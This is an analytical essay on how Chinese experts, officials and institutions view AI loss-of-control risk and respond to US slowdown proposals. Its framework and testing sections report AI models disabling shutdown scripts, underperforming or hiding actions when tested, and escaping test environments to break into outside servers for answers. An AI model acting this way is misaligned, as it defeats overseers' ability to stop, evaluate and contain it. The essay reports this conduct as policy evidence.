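Zeng and Sun did ask Chinese respondents when they expected strong AI. Most thought it was more than ten years off, and the most popular choice was 2050. Zeng and Sun's summary can be read as meaning that around 90 percent expected it only after 2120, and Corvino and Li repeated it in that form. But the detailed results show that the figure, 89.08 percent, is a running total of everyone who chose any date, including "after 2120". Among the honoured experts, only 4.84 percent expected AI to act as autonomously as a human by 2030.

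O'Donovan and colleagues came closest to testing the development-first view by asking whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, but they don't report separate results for China. Of the 3,765 people who named a country, about 300 (8 percent) worked in China. The survey was available only in English, so it probably missed many Chinese researchers who publish and discuss their work mainly in Chinese. Even separate results for those 300 would describe the most internationally connected part of the field in China.

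### Figures from 2026

Xinhua, the state news agency, has the newest figure for the Chinese public. Its *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reported in September that 69 percent of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. It attributed this to practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change, but didn't name the survey or give its sample or question. In a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which Corvino and Li cite, the figure was 78 percent, the highest of any country polled. Optimism may have fallen since then, but it is impossible to tell without knowing whether the surveys asked similar people the same question.

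Researchers outside China have grown more worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The Chinese figures on support for a pause date from 2023 and 2024, before Mythos and Xi's remarks about loss of control, so Chinese opinion could have changed too.

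A survey comparing the two countries would help show how common the view is. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they believe in and how best to address them. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, but possibly also some unexpected agreement between the two countries.

### What members of each group have said

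Nobody has published a poll of Chinese executives or officials, so the evidence has to come from public statements. These show that the view exists among them, but not how many hold it.

Chinese executives are less united than Zhou Hongyi's and Robin Li's remarks suggest. Concordia AI lists Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, among the signatories of statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants wanted governments to register the most capable models and to set "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, supported setting aside a minimum share of staff or money for safety.

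Signing a statement commits a company to very little. The red lines agreed in Beijing included AI systems that improve themselves autonomously. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Whether that crosses the red line depends on how closely people supervise the training. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy in other countries too. DeepSeek did not join a later round of Chinese commitments, perhaps because of indifference, a shortage of staff or a dislike of promises it couldn't keep.

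The blogger has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. If he is right, their executives can easily see what China would lose by falling behind, but the catastrophe that worries Zeng Yi seems unreal to them. That would explain much of the development-first view without any theory about Western culture or American motives. But this is one person's impression, and Eddie Wu's plans for machine thinking at Alibaba don't fit it very well.

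Officials' own views are harder to judge because each official speaks for an institution. In September 2021, a Ministry of Science and Technology document called for AI to always remain under human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cautions that the document was non-binding, came from a single ministry, and didn't necessarily represent the views of the Party's leaders. The same caution applies to the complaint about overhyped models from Sun Weimin, of the internet regulator. Xi's 2026 speech is much stronger evidence of the leaders' views. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the AI regulator had also identified loss of control as a risk. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported the same month that policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, which is compatible with planning for disasters.

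Several of the scientists closest to the leadership have warned about AI's dangers. Gao Wen, who briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote in late 2023 that general AI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". He published this in newspapers run by the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department, where officials would read it. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo in April 2025 and a few months later warned of losing control of AI that improves itself, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported from the Shanghai conference. In a speech to members of the political advisory body that Zhou Hongyi belongs to, Zhu Songchun described the risk of losing control of AI. He also discussed how to build general AI and what advantages China had, so he too both wants the technology and fears it.

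Policy scholars provide the clearest example of the claim that it is too early to worry. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Although this view does not dismiss the danger, it is still open to Zhang Yaqin's objection that preparation may take longer than the time available.

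The table compares these groups on the four claims, with the kind of evidence in brackets. "Unknown" means that no survey or clear statement by a named member of the group settles the matter. Some people in the group may still believe the claim.

| Group | Falling behind is the greater danger | Catastrophe is too distant to plan for | The warnings are a Western story | The warnings are a tactic against China |
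|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Zhou Hongyi agrees and Robin Li comes close (public remarks) | Zhou Hongyi agreed in 2023; Zhang Peng's signature suggests he disagrees (social media post, joint statement) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Officials | A stock phrase in Party circles, but formal policy gives equal weight to both (analysts' reports, policy documents) | Xi disagrees (speech) | Unknown | The Foreign Ministry objects to "threat narratives", which is ambiguous (press conference) |
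| State laboratory scientists | Unknown | Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen disagree (papers, speeches) | Huang's and Zhou Bowen's own warnings count against it (papers, speeches) | Huang's signature on the pause letter suggests he disagrees (open letter) |
| Academics | Zeng Yi disagrees (interview) | Pan Helin agrees; Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin disagree (press quotation, joint statement, remarks) | Unknown | Unknown |
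| Policy scholars | Lu Chuanying supports several of the premises without ranking the dangers (essay) | A state-affiliated think tank partly agrees (report) | Dong Ting partly agrees, but applies the argument to every country (essay) | Yao Xu and colleagues suspect Anthropic's commercial motives (report) |
| Students | Unknown | Most doubt the threat, but nobody asked them when it might arrive (survey) | Unknown | Unknown |

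The claim that the warnings are a Western story has the least support from named people, yet it is the one foreign journalists most readily attribute to China as a whole. According to a photo caption in The Straits Times, the warnings feel remote and distinctly Western to "many in China", but the caption doesn't indicate how many. There is better evidence for the claim that they are a tactic, but most of it comes from policy scholars and Global Times commentators, whose job is to interpret American behaviour. Engineers who build models may think much less about American motives.

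### Biased samples and selected quotations

None of the polls used a random sample of the people it describes, and Concordia AI judged in 2024 that no Chinese poll on AI was fully representative. People who choose to answer a questionnaire about AI tend to have stronger opinions about it than people who ignore it. Suppose that 20 percent of Chinese people who follow AI wanted a pause in April 2023, and that supporters were twice as likely as everyone else to respond. The survey would then get 40 responses from supporters for every 80 from everyone else, and would show 33 percent in favour, almost exactly what the centre found. If supporters were instead half as likely to respond, the same result would mean that half of this group wanted a pause. Surveying more people in the same way would not narrow this range.

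People who worry about AI safety also produced much of this evidence. Zeng Yi ran the 2021 and 2023 surveys, and Huang Tiejun helped the earlier one reach the organisations that invited the experts. A questionnaire that spreads from a safety researcher's WeChat contacts will probably reach people who are more worried than average. This makes 68.41 percent a poor estimate of Chinese opinion, but it matters much less for the finding that people can both want strong AI and fear it, because at least 470 respondents appear to have held both views.

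Fear of the authorities could distort answers in either direction. Corvino and Li kept responses anonymous but needed students' WeChat IDs to pay them, so a cautious student might have given the most acceptable answer. In April 2024 that probably meant approving of AI, regulation and cooperation with the United States, as most of them did. But Americans also strongly support regulating AI, so the students may have meant what they said.

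Collections of quotations have the opposite weakness, since the collector chooses whom to quote. Logogram chose its three scientists because they were among the most vocal on safety. MIRI looked for statements that showed a desire to coordinate on AI, and the Global Times chose experts who distrusted the American companies. Each collection may be accurate, but each would give a reader a very different idea of what Chinese experts think.

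Headlines add to the problem by treating China as if it had a single opinion. The headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* also describes China as calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic". On the same day, The Straits Times reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers described. Some people in China could be denouncing the proposal while others prepare for the risks, and one official could well do both.

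No poll covers executives and officials, and this gap matters most because they decide how fast Chinese laboratories move. Foreigners who meet them at conferences report useful impressions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), for example, draws on four experts, three of whom attended the Shanghai conference. But executives at a conference are usually speaking to customers, investors and regulators as well as to the visitor. A useful poll would make respondents choose between specific outcomes, such as being a year behind the United States or having a 1 percent chance of losing control of a Chinese model. Respondents would also have to trust that no superior could ever see their answers.

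## How Chinese policy receives warnings about loss of control

In their documents, Chinese officials have accepted much of the warning about loss of control, including the idea that an advanced model might resist its operators. They have also recast the warning as one about hostile people, foreign companies or the American government, and they have refused a slowdown designed abroad. No poll shows what they privately believe about loss of control.

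All three responses appeared within three days in September 2026. Amodei published his slowdown proposal on Saturday the 12th. On Sunday, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI and national security. On Monday, a state standards committee issued a new 48-page AI risk framework that warned of AI escaping human control, and the Foreign Ministry complained about "threat narratives". Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported the minister's warnings together with Beijing's refusal to slow down. The committee could not have written its framework in two days, so it was not answering Amodei, and its concern about loss of control predates his proposal.

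### The framework of September 2026

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes the principle of "preventing loss of control", and the Chinese text under it calls for ensuring that AI always remains under human control. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The preface describes a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势) in which AI improves itself, and calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed people's ability to predict and control it.

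The drafters are more specific when they list the flaws of models. They write that a model trying to finish a task may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. They give three examples from industry reports:

- Some models received an order to shut down and kept working, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
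- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

These examples concern whether AI obeys its operators, rather than whether its output is politically acceptable or it runs on Chinese chips. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. They also want research on shared rules for catastrophic risks. This suggests that they don't see loss of control as only a Western idea.

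In the same sentence that proposes rules for catastrophic risks, the committee still calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and repeats the formula of equal weight. It also lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk. A Chinese company could therefore cite the framework to ask for more chips as well as more safety staff.

The drafters criticise closed models because outsiders can't easily audit them. But they also admit that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that its maker can't repair every copy, which is awkward for China's open-source strategy. The scientists at the London meeting in April raised much the same problem about open-weight models.

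The committee published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025, and Sheehan and Singer already noticed growing concern about loss of control in the second. All three versions are guidance, which limits their effect on a laboratory that ignores them. Binding rules may follow for some systems. In August, Meng Fanzhe (2026) wrote in the People's Daily commentary *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Riding the fine horse of AI well") that the government had commissioned a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents.

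### Testing models in China

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has reproduced some of the behaviour that alarmed foreign laboratories. In October, Hu Naying (2026), a safety official at the academy, described the results in *AI越界警示* ("A warning about AI overstepping its limits"). Under particular test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems.

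Hu cautioned that this doesn't prove AI is generally out of control or has a mind of its own. Some of the tests other laboratories reported lacked the safeguards that protect ordinary users. But Hu pointed out that telling an AI not to use the internet is no substitute for disconnecting the network. The article recommends independent tests before the release of highly autonomous models, new tests after major updates, and human confirmation before an AI moves money or operates production equipment.

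Eleven months earlier, a report from CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, had given loss of control only medium-to-low priority. Hu, however, wrote that there was a window to act before the risks spread widely. One official's article doesn't formally change CAICT's ranking, but it suggests that test results can persuade Chinese institutions when American executives can't.

Chinese testing still prioritises issues other than loss of control. According to Concordia AI, CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's 2025 tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai covered faulty code and misuse. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and CAICT rated two models high-risk. This result concerns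 misuse rather than loss of control, because a model that writes malware on request is obeying its user. Evaluators would also have to choose which models to test carefully, because China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited by Thorbecke.

### Warnings in the Party's journals

The strongest official warning appeared in November in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a burst of progress. The blogger jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment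 considers this the strongest statement on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later, so its editors were evidently comfortable with it.

In June, a sister journal had published a very different view. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), described AI as a tool of production without consciousness of its own, and listed panic about machines replacing humans among the misunderstandings that could lead to strategic misjudgement. The contrast shows how much room Party editors allow on the subject, but since the articles are by different writers, it doesn't prove that the Party changed its mind between June and November.

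Even if Yang is right about consciousness, that doesn't make AI safe. As Hu points out, behaviour resembling deception doesn't prove human-like intent but can still do harm.

Qing Yuan also wrote that these dangers cross borders quickly and that no single country can manage them. This contradicts the claim that the Chinese state could simply shut AI down. But Qing Yuan proposes international cooperation and better technology for governing AI as remedies, and attacks export controls and exclusive "small circles" of countries. The essay could make readers much more afraid of AI without making them more willing to slow its development.

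### Warnings recast as other dangers

Chen Yixin's essay shows most clearly how a warning about AI can become a warning about people. He listed six risks, which the financial news service Gelonghui summarised:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated propaganda against China's political system.
2. AI makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper.
3. Foreign spies collect more data, and Chinese users leak it.
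4. Countries with an advantage in AI use controls and closed systems to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms and misused data disrupt social governance.
6. AI changes how wars are fought.

Loss of control is not on the list. The fifth risk comes closest because it covers opaque algorithms and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions. In most of the others, somebody uses AI to harm China, and the AI does what that person wants. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) specifies "hostile use", although its headline could suggest a fear of the technology itself.

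Chen's job partly explains the omission, since he runs an intelligence service and intelligence services look for enemies. The fourth risk is more revealing because it applies the development-first view to threat assessment, making China's limited access to foreign technology a matter of state security. In Cowhig's translation of the essay, Chen also calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", so security is a minimum that development must meet.

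Commentators recast an actual loss of control in a similar way. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Zhong Yan (2026), on *Qiushi*'s website, compared the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers. Zhong accepted that loss of control was a real risk, but mostly blamed American policy for leaving AI to the market and paying little attention to safety. Zhong added that countries must never respond by refusing to develop or use AI.

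Meng also presented the incident as evidence that open models strengthen security. When Hugging Face's engineers investigated the attack, several closed models refused to analyse the attack code because of their safety guardrails. The engineers finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model running on their own computers. The incident does show that defenders may need models that nobody else can restrict. However, an attacker could run the same model, and the incident provides no evidence on whether open models are less likely to escape from a test.

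Yu Yongjie (2026) of the Beijing Youth Daily went furthest in shifting attention from machines to people. In *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("Those most to be feared are the people holding the 'deadly weapon'"), Yu argued that only people, never technology, have caused disasters, and that even a branch can be a deadly weapon. He acknowledged that some models had broken out of experiments, but said their makers still decide whether to develop and release them. He called for a strong state that represents the people's interests and can correct the owners of the technology.

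Yu is right that executives choose to build dangerous systems, and a government that can restrain them has an advantage. But replacing selfish owners with public-spirited ones would not make a model obey. OpenAI's engineers didn't want their models to attack Hugging Face. Measures meant to stop hostile people, such as censorship, counter-espionage and Chinese-made chips, are mostly useless against a Chinese model that ignores a command to stop.

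### The institutions and their powers

China has several bodies that take loss of control seriously, but few can stop a laboratory. The best known abroad is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name.

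The association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that the association mainly represents China in international discussions. Unlike its British and American counterparts, the association did not test models itself, though some of its members did.

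They thought the government backed the association mostly because it wanted a place in global discussions, but they also saw the backing as a victory for people who had worried about catastrophic risks for years. Both could easily be true, since even an official who only wanted a place in those discussions gave Yao and Xue a better platform. Yao and Xue can use it to advise the government, but they can't order a company to delay a release.

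The Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the safety commitments that followed the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. Signatories promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. By AI Frontiers' count, no Chinese signatory had fulfilled these commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed domestic commitments that covered safety teams and testing. CAICT plays a central role in the domestic commitments, according to Concordia AI. Hu calls for action so that safety requirements don't remain on paper, which is a fairly clear sign that some of them have.

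The Shanghai AI Laboratory has turned Zhou Bowen's red and yellow lines into a working procedure. Its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published with Concordia AI in July 2025, sorts models into three zones. Green allows routine use, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means suspending development or deployment. The laboratory tested then-recent models for dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. None crossed a red line, but those models are now far behind the frontier. The framework is one of the few Chinese documents that specify when work should stop, though other companies are free to ignore it.

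Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. He cites scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and he wants strict conditions on the power to prevent abuse. He also rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later.

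The government could probably stop a laboratory without such a law, but a law would settle in advance who decides and on what evidence. Zhou Hui concedes that Chinese legal scholars don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law, and the legislature has not treated one as urgent.

Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), thought that neither China nor the United States was ready for a serious incident. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia thought that China's centralised authority might help it respond better than the United States. Su was discussing the power to act rather than preparedness, which was Wang's subject.

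### Limits on use and limits on speed

Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026 explains why Beijing could accept the warning and refuse the slowdown without contradicting itself. In the official translation quoted by MIRI, Xi called for better measures against loss of control because AI is "advancing at a staggering speed". In the original Chinese, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the safeguards. Xi thus took the speed of AI as a given to which the safeguards have to adjust. Amodei argued the opposite, that AI must slow down because the safeguards can't keep up.

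Xi also compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that covers a thousand *li*, or about 500 kilometres, in a day. He wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Two days later, Xinhua wrote in a commentary that keeping AI safe and controllable did not mean shackling its development. Guo Jiakun repeated Xi's formula in September when he told reporters that faster progress required earlier safeguards. The September refusal was therefore consistent with the July speech, though the tone differed.

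The talks between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November fit the same pattern. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Voice of America found no written statement that included the military agreement Bessent described. China's own record was short and added little, though Thorbecke reported in December, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that it called for keeping AI "always under human control". After an earlier summit in September, Axios reported that the American government had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

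A rule that humans must approve military decisions limits how people may use AI, but it doesn't require a laboratory in either country to train its next model more slowly. An incident channel would restrict the two countries even less, and could be valuable if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other. Chinese officials have also accepted the idea of an emergency stop. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

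| Proposal | Who made it | Would it slow development? | Response in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | Chinese government, among many others | No | Official policy |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Trump and Xi, by the American account | No | Agreed in talks, but missing from written statements |
| Suspend dangerous experiments and models in an emergency | Experts at the World Internet Conference; Zhou Hui | Only in an emergency | Published but not adopted |
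| Slow down slightly to make superintelligence safe | Zeng Yi | Yes | Published in People's Daily but not adopted |
| Slow the frontier while preserving America's lead | Amodei | Yes | Rejected |

The emergency proposal in the table comes from a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. According to Concordia AI, the experts wanted a UN-centred international system that could suspend risky experiments and halt model deployment after identifying a catastrophic risk. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

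### Development first or distrust of the messenger

The refusal has two plausible explanations. Chinese officials may think falling behind is the greater danger, whoever proposes a slowdown, or they may object because the people proposing it also want to restrict China. If the first explanation is right, they should also reject a slowdown proposed by a Chinese scientist. If the second is right, they should reject even a less demanding request when it comes from an American.

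The evidence gives more support to the first explanation. Zeng Yi argued in People's Daily, the Party's own newspaper, that it was better to slow the pace slightly and build a firm foundation for safety. Nobody could mistake him for someone trying to contain China, but no policy followed. Meanwhile, Xi agreed to talk about guardrails with Trump, whose government restricts China's chip supply. Trump had called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in September, according to The News International. Evidently, Beijing can reach an agreement with an American it distrusts if the agreement doesn't slow China down.

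Distrust still matters because it raises the expected loss from a slowdown. In the earlier calculation, the development-first view makes *F*, the loss from falling behind, large, and distrust of the Americans makes *q*, the added chance of falling behind, large. China's expected loss was 8 under Amodei's plan, compared with 5 from going fast. Halving either *q* or *F* would reduce the 8 to 4 and make the slowdown worth joining. On these illustrative figures, neither cause is sufficient without the other, so the two explanations complement each other.

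Chinese analysts and their foreign colleagues also describe the two causes together. Su gave a development-first reason, calling AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not jeopardise after years of catching up. The News International added that Amodei's support for chip controls gave China grounds for suspicion. In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan blamed falling trust between the great powers for the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessment. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei's concerns and the Chinese government's.

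### Chinese readers of Western warnings

Distrust has not stopped Chinese people from reading Western warnings. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four long essays on advanced AI. The essays included Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) and "AI 2027", a scenario in which China and the United States race to build superintelligence. Duff estimated that coverage of each of these two reached more than a million readers.

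Of the 61 sources, 85 percent took no position on Amodei's essay, so Duff's phrase "serious, sympathetic engagement" is a little stronger than that figure supports. But few were hostile. A popular WeChat account described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he was already well known for supporting chip controls and his essay treated the Communist Party as a grave threat.

Many readers never saw that part. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between China and the United States, and the share was 18 percent for Amodei's essay. One financial news provider published an almost complete translation but omitted the paragraph about the Party. A recruitment company's version replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". Duff attributes most of these changes to the caution of individual writers and editors, and thinks audiences may also have been more interested in the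 technology.

When Chinese writers removed the hostility to China from the January essay, readers took the rest seriously. In September, Amodei's proposal reached Chinese officials and state newspapers with the chip controls and the American lead still included, and they attacked his motives. The comparison is imperfect because technology blogs have different readers from the Global Times, and the January essay didn't ask China to join a slowdown. It is still some of the best evidence that distrust affects how people in China receive a warning, even if it doesn't determine what the government will agree to.

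Warnings from foreign authors can also get a fair hearing. Two days before Amodei's proposal, Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm") retold an essay by Jakub Pachocki at length. The site reported his admission that no laboratory had worked out how to monitor and align advanced AI, and it didn't dismiss him as a salesman.

Duff suggests that such reading could influence policy, citing Sheehan's research on how Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers digest foreign debates and feed them into regulations. The September framework is probably an example. It describes a model disabling a shutdown script, which closely resembles experiments that Western researchers had published on American models. A Chinese standards committee now uses this case to tell Chinese companies what can go wrong.
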